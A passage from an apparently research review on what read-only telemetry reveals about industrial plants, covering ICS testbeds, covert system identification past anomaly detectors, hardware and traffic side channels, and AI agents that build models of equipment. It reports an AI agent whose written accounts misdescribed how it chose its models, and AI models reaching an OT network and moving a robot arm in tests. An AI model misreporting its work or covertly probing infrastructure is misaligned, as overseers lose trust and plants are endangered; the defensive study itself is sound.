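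Researchers examined where knowledge of an industrial process resides, using a small testbed with two water tanks and the kinds of equipment that real utilities use: a controller, an operator's touch panel, a historian and a link to a remote control centre. No single device gave a complete picture of the process.

Much of the difficulty lay in matching the data to physical equipment. An industrial system identifies each measurement or command by an address, such as a location in a controller's memory, and engineers can attach a readable name to it, such as "Valve 1". Green and colleagues describe working out how addresses, names and equipment relate as one of the most time-consuming parts of the work. They compared two copies of the same control program. The copy from an engineer's workstation had titles and comments showing which valve a given line concerned. The copy from the controller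 had none, and they judged it extremely difficult to analyse without further information.

Among the other sources, the operator's panel showed the layout of the process and what an operator could see and change. The historian's configuration matched names to addresses and indicated which values mattered to the people running the site. Network traffic contained the measurements themselves and showed which devices exchanged them, but it was a good basis for modelling the process only once the reader knew what each value represented.

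The piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing of pipes, vessels, valves and sensors, supplied what Ceccato and colleagues could not infer. It also showed mechanical parts that do not appear in the control program, such as the testbed's check valves, which stop water from flowing backwards. An observer who studied only the program and its data might plan on a reverse flow that could not happen.

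Manuals and other documents can also describe dangerous conditions that a plant's telemetry does not cover. Green and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer's specification stating how long a centrifugal pump can run dry before it is damaged. A well-run plant's telemetry will never contain that figure, because its operators do not let the pump run dry.

An AI agent that diagnoses faults needs labelled data. A useful maintenance feed identifies a value as the outlet pressure of pump 3, in bar, with an alarm at a stated limit, rather than by its memory address. An organisation may also give the agent manuals, drawings and maintenance records so that it can explain what it finds. If so, the organisation has already matched the numbers to the equipment, a slow task that Green and colleagues regarded as a major obstacle for an outsider.

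The researchers' evidence is a demonstration by people who had built the testbed. They did not test outsiders with one source of information removed at a time, so they cannot say how much each source contributed. They still concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption that operators would detect at once.

Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) challenged that view in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*. In simulations of a chemical plant, they found that an abstract diagram of the control loops could replace a detailed process model when the aim was simply to force a shutdown. The two results are compatible, since an emergency shutdown is an obvious disruption. Together they suggest that a model learned from telemetry adds little for an adversary who only wants to stop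 a plant, and more for one who wants a precise or hidden effect. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues also compared what ten earlier studies had assumed an attacker would know. Eight assumed access to the historian, the source that organisations are now most inclined to open to an AI agent.

### Whether defenders can notice the learning

An observer who can interfere with a steady plant does not have to wait for a start-up to learn its dynamics. They can disturb the plant slightly and watch the response, which is called active identification. This requires more than read-only access, but it indicates the value of read-only access, because an adversary with a model already learned from telemetry might not need to disturb the plant.

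*Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues, 2026) studied whether anomaly detectors would notice such disturbances on real hardware. The testbed had an industrial motor, an electronic drive that regulates its speed, and a controller that exchanges data with the drive every two milliseconds. The adversary had physically inserted a computer into the connection between the controller and the drive, and could read and rewrite both the speed command and the speed reading. Two anomaly detectors monitored the readings that reached the controller.

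The motor ran at a constant 1,500 revolutions per minute. Mattos and colleagues state that a passive recording at this speed was uninformative, as the theory predicts, so the adversary had to disturb the motor to learn its dynamics. The smallest disturbance they tried changed the speed by at most 0.5 per cent. The detectors detected it in all five runs, and one detector's score averaged 88 times its alarm threshold.

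The adversary was easy to detect at this stage because they had no model yet. Without one, they could not replace the true readings with plausible false ones, so the whole disturbance appeared in the data. Once Mattos and colleagues supplied a model, the adversary could refine it using some small disturbances that neither detector noticed, but larger ones set off an alarm in every run. The model predicted how the motor speeds up but not how it briefly overshoots its new speed, and the overshoot revealed the larger disturbances.

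Mattos and colleagues conclude that the adversary must get the first model from somewhere else, such as prior knowledge, offline measurements, or passive observation of routine setpoint changes. Passive observation needs only read access, so an adversary with a log that included a few ordinary speed changes could skip the step that the detectors caught every time. The study did not test this route from start to finish, but it gives a concrete reason to think that reading data first can make later interference harder to notice.

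The adversary's calculations fit easily within the network's two-millisecond cycle, taking less than a ten-thousandth of it even for the most complex model. More complex models hid the adversary no better than a simple one, because they were linear and could not represent the drive's fixed limit on acceleration. Mattos and colleagues timed only the calculations, however, and computed the detectors' scores afterwards as if the false readings had arrived instantly and without loss. They therefore did not establish whether delays from intercepting the traffic would have exposed the adversary.

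The way the defender sets the alarm mattered more. The detectors had to tolerate the motor's normal start-up, including a short overshoot, so their thresholds were high at all times. Mattos and colleagues estimate that leaving the start-up out of the calibration would have cut one threshold from about 340 to 2 and the other from 317 to 5. The disturbances that went undetected in the experiment would then have been much harder to hide. However, the motor would go unmonitored for a period after every restart, unless the detector could recognise a restart and switch to a different threshold. The detectors also used only the speed readings, whereas a stronger defender might check them against the commands.

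A month earlier, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) reported a more worrying result from a simulation in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*: an adversary could fully identify a simulated motor while staying below the alarm limit. That motor was perfectly linear and its data had no noise. On the real drive, which was not linear, the first attempt to learn failed to stay hidden.

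### From the laboratory to a full-scale site

Much of this research also lacks a physical plant. De Sá, Carmo and Machado, in *System Identification Attacks, Model-based Offensives and Countermeasures in Networked Control Systems*, summarise work in which the motor and the heavy-water reactor were both simulations. They also describe a demonstration on commercial industrial hardware, but a second controller stood in for the plant. Such a set-up can show that an attack works on a real network with real equipment, but not that a learned model would match a machine with friction, wear and imperfect sensors.

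The motor study also had only six unknown numbers, whereas a water company may have hundreds of pumps and valves that operators sometimes adjust by hand. Green and colleagues add that even two sites of the same type differ in scale, age, equipment and configuration, so an attacker would need to learn the process afresh at each one. Success on a two-tank testbed is therefore weak evidence of how long the same work would take at a city's waterworks.

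We can learn more about large plants from failures on small ones. If data from one motor running at constant speed reveals nothing about its dynamics, data from a thousand such motors will not either. The gaps that Ceccato and colleagues found should also persist at larger sites, at least for a reader who has only unlabelled values, because more tanks can be connected in more ways that fit the same log.

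But a full-scale site may be easier to learn in some respects. It may have years of stored data, including faults and emergency shutdowns that no laboratory would stage. It may also run several similar pumps at different loads and keep drawings and maintenance notes for all of them. Studies based on a six-hour log or a two-second start-up have none of this material, so they may underestimate what an agent with broad read access could learn.

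None of these studies gave the historian of a working site to a reader who did not know the plant and then measured how well the reader's model predicted what the plant did next. An operator could run that test on stored data without touching any equipment. The operator could also repeat it with the labels removed, or with the drawings added, to find out which of them the reader depended on most.

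## Side-channel studies of readings thought to be harmless

The best-measured examples of readings that revealed more than anyone expected come from computing, because researchers can test a processor far more easily than a waterworks. Most involve a side channel, an observable by-product of operation, such as timing or power use, that reveals something the system's owner did not mean to disclose. In some cases, a manufacturer had given ordinary users access to the reading so that they could monitor their equipment, and later withdrew that access.

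### Processor energy counters

Intel processors keep running totals of the energy they use so that they can stay within their power and temperature limits. Programmers also use the totals to compare how much energy programs consume, and data centres use them to manage power across a rack of servers. From 2013, Linux could let any logged-in user read the totals, according to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*.

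The energy totals looked too crude to reveal a secret. According to Intel's documentation, they updated about once a millisecond, and a processor can carry out millions of instructions in that time. Each total also covered every program running at the time. One researcher had already tried to recover an encryption key from the totals and concluded that they changed too slowly.

*PLATYPUS*, a study by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues made public in November 2020, showed that this conclusion was wrong. A processor's energy use varies slightly with the data it handles, and the energy totals reflected this variation on eight of the nine processors they tested. The exception was an older model that estimated its energy use instead of measuring it. Some totals also changed much more often than the documentation stated, up to 20,000 times a second.

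In the most serious results, Lipp and colleagues recovered one encryption key from an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read, and another from the kernel, the core of Linux. They also found where in memory the kernel sits, which Linux chooses at random from 512 positions to make attacks harder. The person reading the totals needed no special privileges for any of these results.

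| Secret | Conditions | Measuring time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in an enclave | Little other activity | 26 hours | All 16 bytes |
| Key in an enclave | Realistic | 277 hours | 12 of 16 bytes, few enough missing to find by trial |
| Key in the kernel | Little other activity | 50 hours | 15 of 16 bytes |
| Position of the kernel | One related protection turned off | About 20 seconds | Correct in all 500 trials |

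Other activity on the machine made the last result much less reliable. When other programs kept the processor half busy, the success rate fell to 22 per cent, and taking ten times as many measurements raised it only to 46 per cent.

Besides reading the totals, an attacker had to run a program on the same machine and, to recover a key, make the target repeatedly encrypt large amounts of known data. For this reason, Lipp and colleagues accept that whether recovering a key is practical depends on the target. Intel described most attacks of this kind as difficult and time-consuming, and rated the problem medium in severity.

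Intel and the Linux developers nevertheless decided to restrict access to the energy totals. On 10 November 2020 the developers limited reading them to root, the administrator's account (*ChangeLog 5.9.8*, 2020). Intel's reason was that it knew of no explicit need for unprivileged software to read them. Brown's *powercap*, the note that accompanies the change, explains that the developers did not switch the totals off because some privileged programs need them, including one that manages the processor's temperature, and these programs do not pass the readings on to ordinary users.

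Monitoring tools lost some of their access and some of their precision. According to Intel's guidance, third-party programs must now run as root to keep reading the totals. Root can change almost anything on a computer, so a program that only needs to read a number gains the power to rewrite the system, which is far from least privilege. Judging from the temperature manager, it would be better for one trusted program to read the totals and give other programs only what they need.

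On machines that use enclaves, Intel also added random noise to the energy totals, which made them less precise. An enclave is supposed to keep data secret even from root, so restricting the totals to root does not protect it. In Intel's illustration, a program that uses 169 joules with one piece of data and 171 with another might now show anything from 165 to 185 joules with either. The noise has little effect over long intervals. The reported power typically differs from the true figure by less than 2 per cent when a tool samples once a second, but by 5 to 15 per cent when it samples ten times a second. The processor still uses the exact figures for its own power control.

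*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that public cloud providers restrict hardware telemetry because of side channels, so customers have to estimate their software's energy use from other counters.

These changes closed the easiest route but left others open. *DeepTheft* (2023) found that programs could still read the totals on some rented Amazon machines and, with the then-current version of Docker, from inside a container, a package that isolates software from the rest of a machine. In 2024 Intel had to extend its noise to another place where privileged software could read the same energy use. AMD, like Intel, withdrew ordinary users' access on Linux, according to *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023), which found a similar leak in Apple's processors.

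Some later attacks do not need the totals. A processor that reaches its power limit slows down, so the time a program takes can reveal something about power use. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that relied on this effect. Timing can therefore still expose information about power use after an operator withdraws the power readings.

### Graphics processors

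Graphics processors (GPUs) have a similar history, except that one of the readings remained accessible. Their performance counters record how heavily a program uses each part of the chip, which helps developers find out why the program runs slowly. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that someone running a program on a GPU could use such information to infer what another program on it was doing, including which website a browser was displaying. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in a public list of security flaws, rates the problem as medium and states that an attacker needs local access to the machine.

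NVIDIA, which made the GPUs, kept the counters because its own developer tools depend on them, but it advised administrators to block other users' access. Installing the new driver did not block access by itself, and administrators had to take further steps, according to release notes quoted in a forum post, *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) notes that by 2025 newer GPUs often disabled the counters or reserved them for root.

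Chaudhuri and colleagues found that ordinary users could still read a GPU's power use and temperature. The readings came only about seven times a second, but two minutes of them were enough for a classifier to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. It did about as well when other programs ran on the same GPU. However, the test covered eight published models, and the classifier had been trained on recordings of each one, so it only had to recognise a familiar model, which is much easier than working out the design of an unfamiliar one.

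NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as GPUs divided among several customers, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. This advice protects only customers whose operators follow it. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a divided GPU in the autumn of 2026. A program with no special privileges and only a small share of the GPU could read the power use of the whole device.

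Fu and colleagues then tested whether that reading could reveal something about a person. They set up a service in which a language model held private text from 60 fictional authors. An unprivileged account sent the same public text to each author's session, received no reply, and monitored the power reading. Estimates of the authors' ages based on these readings had an average error of 9.64 years. Always guessing the median age of the authors in the training data would have given an average error of 11.33 years.

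The age estimate improved by less than two years, and the observer needed repeated requests, reference sessions and calibration to achieve that, so the result is a weak threat to privacy today. But few people would have expected a whole GPU's power reading to depend at all on the age of someone whose text a model had read earlier. Fu and colleagues advise operators to treat such readings as customers' data.

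Some leaks between customers do not depend on monitoring, so an operator cannot prevent them by restricting who may read the telemetry. *PAGE404* (2026) describes one in the hardware that tracks memory use on certain GPUs. It let one customer tell ten kinds of workload apart with 94 per cent accuracy.

### Household electricity meters

A household electricity meter measures only the total power a home draws, but appliances change that total in characteristic ways. A kettle adds a large, steady load for a few minutes, and a refrigerator adds a small one at regular intervals. In the 1980s, the engineer George Hart used these patterns to work out which appliances were running without fitting a sensor to each. He wanted to help utilities study demand, but he warned in 1989 that the same method could be used for surveillance.

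How much an electricity meter reveals about a household depends on the interval between readings. A monthly total shows little more than the size of the bill. Readings every 15 minutes can show when people get up, go out and go to bed. In 2012 Ulrich Greveler and colleagues in Germany found that readings every two seconds could, in favourable conditions, reveal what a television was showing, because the picture's brightness affects how much power the set uses.

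The response came mainly from legislators and courts, since a utility cannot issue bills without reading the meter. In 2009 the Dutch senate refused to make smart meters compulsory, partly because of privacy concerns. In 2018 a US federal appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the US Constitution by collecting readings every fifteen minutes and keeping them for up to three years. The court found the search reasonable because the city did it to run its electricity service, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

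### Encrypted chatbot traffic

Someone who records encrypted internet traffic can learn about its contents without sending anything, much as the reader of a meter can learn about a home. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its length or the time it was sent, and an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record both. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used the lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

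In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the replies. They projected how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 of the models, an observer could find between 5 and 20 per cent of the relevant conversations without flagging any others. For two Amazon models, only about one in a thousand flagged conversations would be relevant.

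McDonald and Bar Or caution that these figures extrapolate from a test in which the topic was far more common. They tested only one topic and one question at a time. Real traffic is also noisier, although an observer might watch the same person over many conversations.

The two researchers, both at Microsoft, told the providers about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not answer. OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each piece of a reply. Although this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent in a test on one model, McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone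 had used the method outside research.

Encrypted traffic can still reveal which language model someone is using and what they are using it for. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models. A classifier identified the model correctly 97.7 per cent of the time and the category of question, out of six, 76.7 per cent of the time. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, and could still recognise the tasks from a single agent's traffic. The researchers ran the models on their own computers, so their results do not measure how well commercial providers' defences work.

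### What the successful observers had in common

These observers all had readings frequent enough for what they wanted to learn, but the frequency they needed varied widely. Recovering an encryption key took many readings a second, identifying an AI model took seven a second, and one every fifteen minutes is enough to follow a household's day. As with the fast and slow tanks that Ceccato and colleagues studied, the frequency needed depends on how fast the process changes, so an industrial operator cannot assume that slow telemetry is safe.

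Long records helped when single readings were poor. Lipp and colleagues needed more than eleven days of measurements to find a key under realistic conditions, and McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers kept improving as they collected more traffic. But a longer record helps only if the event of interest recurs. The readers of the energy counters could make the processor repeat an operation at will, whereas a read-only agent has to wait for the event to happen again.

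The observers also relied heavily on prior knowledge. In the chatbot and GPU studies, they had labelled examples from the same models that they later tried to recognise. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the right answer was always on the observer's list. If a model or task had been missing, the classifier would have had to choose a wrong one. In De Sá and colleagues' motor study, the observer knew the form of the equations and lacked only the numbers. An outsider may find such knowledge hard to obtain, although anyone can buy access to a commercial chatbot or a pump of a common make and record examples.

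### How far the analogy goes

Most of these studies recovered a secret or identified an activity. Neither is a model of how a system responds when somebody interferes with it. A key is a fixed string of bytes that its finder can check by decrypting something, whereas a model of a plant is only approximate, and whoever holds it may have no safe way to check it. Someone who learns from a meter that a house is empty could not predict from that how its wiring would behave under a fault.

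*Energon* comes closest to connecting a reading with damage. Chaudhuri and colleagues built substitutes for two of Google's image-recognition models, using details of the kind that the power readings had revealed, and used the substitutes to prepare misleading images. These images fooled the original models in 83 to 99 per cent of cases. But an adversary would also need to be able to submit images to the original models, which is a disruption resource rather than read access. Chaudhuri and colleagues report no attempt with substitutes of the wrong design, so it is unknown how much of the success came from the power readings.

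In the studies with the strongest results, the observer also had more than read access. Lipp and colleagues assumed that the reader could run programs on the target's machine and, to recover keys, could choose the data being encrypted. Fu and colleagues' observer could send requests to the sessions of the people it was studying. In system identification terms, these observers supplied their own excitation. The studies of the household meter and the recorded chatbot traffic are better analogies for a read-only agent, because their observers only watched the target. Those observers learned about activities and topics, which are much coarser information than an encryption key.

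In other respects, an agent could learn more from plant telemetry than these studies suggest. A side channel is a faint trace of something the designers tried to hide, and anyone reading it has to separate it from the noise of everything else on the machine. Plant telemetry measures the process directly, usually with a label and a unit. If a total for a whole processor can reveal differences in the data inside it, labelled pressures and flows very likely reveal something about the pump that produced them.

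The studies also don't show how common such surprises are. Researchers look for interfaces that leak and publish when they find one, but they have little reason to write a paper about a reading that turned out to be harmless. The cases therefore show that experts can be wrong about what a reading reveals, as they were about the energy counters, but not that most harmless-looking readings leak sensitive information.

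The warning applies to AI agents better than the remedies do. Intel could close its counters to ordinary users because it saw no need for them to read the totals, but a maintenance agent needs its readings. If a plant operator copied the Linux rule and reserved telemetry for trusted programs, the agent would normally count as trusted and keep its access.

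## Tests of AI agents that build models from data

A trusted agent that can read a plant's telemetry still has to turn it into a model. In the studies of motors and water tanks, specialists did much of this work. De Sá and colleagues chose the form of the motor's equations, for instance, and Ceccato and colleagues decided what kinds of relation to search for. Someone must also choose a fitting method and check the model against new data. If only specialists could do this work, a maintenance agent might read telemetry for years without building a model accurate enough to help anyone do damage. In 2026, several research groups gave all of this work to AI agents.

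### Three laboratory systems

In *ASPIRE*, Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026) gave recorded data from three pieces of equipment to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent could write and run code, search the web and start helper agents. It had to deliver its models as equations and recommend one before anybody tested it. Separate software, called the harness, hid the test data from the agent and calculated the models' errors.

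One record covered 90 seconds of a small wheeled robot driving across a floor. Another covered about 35 seconds of a motor turning a vertical disc, with an off-centre weight and a felt pad that made the disc swing, drag and stick as the pad pressed against it. The last covered two hours of a 40-litre laboratory fermenter partly filled with water, in which the pressure above the water depended on how fast air flowed in and how far an outlet valve was open. For the disc and the fermenter, the agent received further data for comparing its candidate models.

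To test a model, the harness gave it a measured starting state and the recorded inputs, then let it run without correction. The robot models ran for five seconds at a time and the fermenter models for about 100 minutes. Errors can build up, so this is usually harder than predicting only the next reading.

The agent attempted each system ten times, five with a description of the system and five without. All 30 runs produced valid models, meaning the equations were complete and passed the harness's checks. Each run cost between $0.96 and $3.38, and runs took 9 to 21 minutes on average, depending on the task. The table gives the average errors of the recommended models, along with those of two established tools. PySR searches for equations by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates, and PySINDy picks a few terms from a fixed library.

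| System | Predicted quantity | Agent with description | Agent without description | Best standard tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | Position (m) | 0.0430 | 0.0401 | 0.0504 (PySR) |
| Disc with friction | Angle (radians) | 0.0417 | 0.0408 | 0.0363 (PySR) |
| Fermenter | Pressure (bar) | 0.0232 | 0.0225 | 0.0284 (PySINDy) |

The agent's typical errors were therefore about 4 centimetres, 2.4 degrees and 0.02 bar. It did better than both tools on the robot and the fermenter. PySR had a slightly lower average error on the disc, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the agent's runs. The last column favours the tools, because it shows whichever of their two settings did best on the test data, which nobody could have known in advance. A poor setting could cause large errors. At its default setting, PySINDy dropped every term containing a command to the robot, so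 its model predicted almost no movement and was wrong by 21 centimetres.

No human specialist took part in this comparison, but an earlier study allows a rough comparison with specialists' work. *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public benchmark on which many researchers have reported results. A pump feeds an upper water tank, which drains into a lower one, and the model must predict the lower tank's level from the pump's input. After trying 15 designs on 68 minutes of data, the agent reached an error of 0.298, in line with the best published results. This test was also harder in one respect, because the data did not include the upper tank's level.

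The same agent modelled the flight of a palm-sized drone. Within three attempts, it matched the best result that a random search had found in thirty. However, Piga and Forgione acknowledge that information about the test data may have indirectly influenced the agent's choices. *ASPIRE* is stronger evidence because its harness sealed the test data, although its researchers had used that data while developing the system.

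So for small systems like these, an agent can do much of the modelling that specialists used to do, at a cost that would deter almost nobody.

### Withholding the description

In half of their runs, Derner and colleagues hid what the agent was modelling. They gave columns names such as x₁ and x₂ and left out the units, the purpose and the physical requirements. This did not increase the average error on any of the three systems. In seven of the ten runs on the robot and the disc, the agent produced the same kind of physical equation as it had with a description. It therefore did not need to recognise the equipment and recall a textbook model of it.

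The robot models were slightly more accurate when the agent did not have the description. The agent recommended a standard equation for a wheeled vehicle when it had the description. Four of the five models it recommended without the description included a range of small commands that produced no response. This feature also lowered the error of some models that the agent considered but did not recommend when it had the description.

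The description had more effect on the models' predictions in unusual conditions. When the agent was told about the disc's friction, it always included a mechanism that let the disc stick at rest. Without the description, it never did, and all five of its models predicted that a disc at rest in its lowest position, with no voltage, would start to move. This mistake hardly affected the average error, because less than a quarter of the test data showed the disc coming to rest.

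The fermenter shows a similar difference. The agent modeled the balance of gas flowing in and out, using about six fitted numbers, when it had a description, and used a cubic polynomial with about nineteen fitted numbers when it didn't. The two models were about equally accurate on the test data, but there is no physical reason for a polynomial to stay accurate outside the conditions it was fitted to. *ASPIRE* reports no test of either in such conditions, which are often the ones that matter for harm.

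These results are consistent with Green and colleagues' finding that matching numbers to equipment was one of the slowest parts of understanding an industrial process. Even without a description, the agent knew the time between samples and which columns were inputs, system states and the output to predict. Somebody had already done much of the sorting that an outsider with a controller's raw memory would have to do.

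Agents may be able to help with that sorting too. In a separate session, Derner and colleagues started with only the robot's data files. An interviewing agent worked out what the columns probably meant, asked six questions about what it could not determine from the data, and proposed a task whose main features matched those of the task the researchers had written by hand. This cost 46 cents. But the agent needed a person who knew the answers, and a robot has far fewer signals than a waterworks.

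### Conditions that a plant may not meet

*ASPIRE* requires every state to be measured or to follow directly from a measurement. The user must also specify how the measurements relate to the states and choose a single output for judging the model. A pumping station would often not meet these conditions, because sediment may be narrowing a pipe that has no sensor, and an operator may care about twenty pressures at once. The water-tank benchmark shows that an agent can handle one hidden level. Derner and colleagues have not yet extended their own system to hidden states and several outputs.

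The data also came mostly from experiments designed to be informative. The robot received random commands that changed once a second. The disc's motor received a random voltage, except in runs where the disc swung freely until it stopped. Piga and Forgione's drone data included random motor commands and sharp reversals of direction. *ASPIRE* does not state how the fermenter's valve positions and air flows were chosen, so the fermenter data could have come from either routine operation or an experiment.

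The studies therefore show what an agent can do with well-excited data. Even a very capable agent could not have used the steady night's log to tell the two heated rooms apart. An agent with a year of history might find a few informative hours in it, but these tests did not measure that ability, because the researchers had already selected and trimmed the records.

### Reports that did not match the logs

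Each of the agent's models came with a written record explaining its terms, where each number came from and how the agent arrived at the equation. Derner and colleagues checked the records for the 30 recommended models against logs of the agent's actions. An AI model made the first assessment, and the researchers verified it by hand. The records fully satisfied 132 of 150 items and partly satisfied the other 18.

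The most common fault, found in nine records, was an inaccurate or unsupported claim about how the agent chose the model's structure. For example, in some records a choice was attributed to an analysis that the agent ran only afterwards. In others, a comparison was described as covering all the data when it covered only part. The fitted values always matched the agent's calculations.

An accurate record could also mislead a hasty reader. In one fermenter model, the agent gave 0.5 per second as the rate at which the pressure returns to normal with the valve fully open. The agent noted in its record that this was the highest value it had allowed, to keep the calculation stable. The model predicted the test data well, but a reader who took the figure for a measured property of the vessel would be wrong.

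These faults did not make the models less accurate, so they do little to protect a plant. They matter more to an operator who wants to find out what a maintenance agent has learned, because the agent's account of how it reached its conclusions may be wrong. The operator would do better to rely on saved copies of the code the agent ran and the results it received.

### A network that needs no fitting

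An agent that writes equations leaves such a trail. Another approach predicts how a new system will behave without fitting a model to it. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (Rufolo, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on a very large number of simulated systems. The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it is tiny by comparison, with about 5.5 million adjustable weights, and it handles only numbers.

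For each simulated system, the network received a record of inputs and outputs, followed by a new series of inputs. It had to predict the outputs that these would produce. In simplified form,

predicted outputs = M(record, latest readings, new inputs; φ),

where φ stands for the network's weights. During training, the researchers adjusted φ to reduce the errors across all the systems, which took one or two days on a single graphics card. After that φ stayed fixed. To model a new system, a user supplies its record, and the network's predictions change because the record is different. Half of the network condenses the record into an internal description of the system, and the other half uses that description to simulate the response.

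One could train such a network on thousands of simulated rooms, some draughty and some well insulated. Given a log in which the heater goes off and the temperature drops from 20 degrees to 18, the network could predict how that room would respond to any other use of the heater. It would predict directly from the log, without first solving for the two numbers a and b as least squares would.

Rufolo and colleagues tested the network on measurements from three real benchmark systems that it had not trained on. Its error was slightly lower than that of the best conventional method in the comparison on one system and slightly higher on the other two. Each set of predictions took less than six seconds, while most of the conventional models took between a minute and an hour to train and one type took up to a day. On the pair of water tanks, which was one of the three systems, the network's error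 was 0.429, well above the 0.298 of Piga and Forgione's agent, which had been free to design a model for those tanks.

The network did much worse on a simulated chemical reactor, where both the reactor and the pattern of inputs were unlike anything in its training. With outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its error was 1.249, worse than always guessing the average. After brief further training on the original kind of simulated system, but with inputs like the reactor's, the error fell to 0.242. When the further training used about 800 simulated reactors instead, the error fell to 0.115, close to the measurement noise of 0.1.

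The less demanding of these remedies requires knowing only what the reactor's inputs look like, which anyone who can read the telemetry can see. But the reactor's input switched at random throughout, so the record was rich in excitation. The result does not show that the network could learn from a reactor held steady.

Training on many systems gives the network prior knowledge, which helps when the new system resembles the old ones. It can also lead the network to produce a guess that looks confident. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best forecast averages over every process that could have produced the record, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a network had been trained only on the two rooms from the heating example, equally often. After a steady night at 20 degrees, the well-insulated room would cool to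 18 at the next step and the draughty one to 16. The network's best prediction would be 17, which is wrong for both rooms.

A longer record helps narrow down what kind of process produced the data. Butera and colleagues gave two pretrained forecasting models a day or so of recent readings, plus an older stretch from the same source that ended two weeks earlier. On most of their data, which covered traffic, energy and climate, adding more of the old readings reduced the error about as much as extending the recent ones. Readings that old should have had little direct bearing on the next day, so the researchers conclude that the models were using them partly to identify the kind of process involved.

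This suggests that telemetry can remain informative about a plant long after it is too old to help judge the plant's present state. However, those forecasting models read only a single series of measurements, without the commands that influenced it, so they had the usual limits of passive data.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

The agents and networks described so far used only the data they were given. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that can also run experiments. It keeps a set of candidate models, weights each by how well it explains the data so far, and asks a language model for new candidates when none fits. It then chooses the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most, runs it, and updates the weights.

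In the heated room, such an agent would have two candidate models that predict the same steady temperature but different temperatures after the heater goes off. It would therefore turn the heater off instead of waiting through the night. A read-only agent might be just as able to identify which event would be informative, but it could not cause that event.

Murphy lets its agent run experiments because observation alone typically cannot determine which hidden mechanisms are at work. If the agent chooses its experiments well, it needs only a few. On a simulated neuron, the agent started with two experiments and chose eight more. On simulated chemical reactions, it could set seven conditions, including temperature and acidity. After 15 experiments, it recovered the exact form of one standard reaction law and came close on a more complicated one, where a rival method failed badly. The rival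 was more accurate on another law.

The agent did far more than read in these successes, so they are not evidence about read-only access. They do show what an agent loses when it cannot intervene, and they suggest one way it might regain some of that. Derner and colleagues plan to have their agent advise the user on which data to collect next, so that the record covers conditions it currently misses. This is sensible for ordinary engineering, but at a plant, an agent with no write access could ask an engineer to change a setpoint for an hour, and the engineer might well agree. The agent's permission would still be read-only, but the operator would have lost whatever protection came from the plant running steadily.

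### Agents in an industrial test laboratory

Tests of AI agents on industrial equipment have mostly examined what the agents can do. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that AI models had met every objective across eight scenarios in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved a robot arm (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*).

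The tests are good evidence that current models can find their way around industrial systems they have not seen before. This weakens the old reassurance that few people understand such equipment. But these agents could act from the start, and moving an arm requires much less knowledge of a process than producing a precise or hidden effect in it, so the tests don't show how much a record of earlier operation would have helped. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises its assessments and its more than 200 specialists in protecting OT.

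### The missing comparison

None of the studies reviewed here gave an AI agent read-only access to a plant's telemetry and then measured what it had learned about causing or preventing harm. *ASPIRE* measured how well an agent could model equipment, but not what anyone could do with the model. Booz Allen's tests of what agents could do did not compare agents that had read the plant's history with agents that had not.

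*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defensive agent that comes fairly close to the case of a read-only agent learning system dynamics from telemetry. The agent trained on 14 days of industrial network traffic, and it uses six counts of network packets to decide whether to reboot a live process. But it monitors the network rather than the process, and it isn't read-only, because it can reboot the process.

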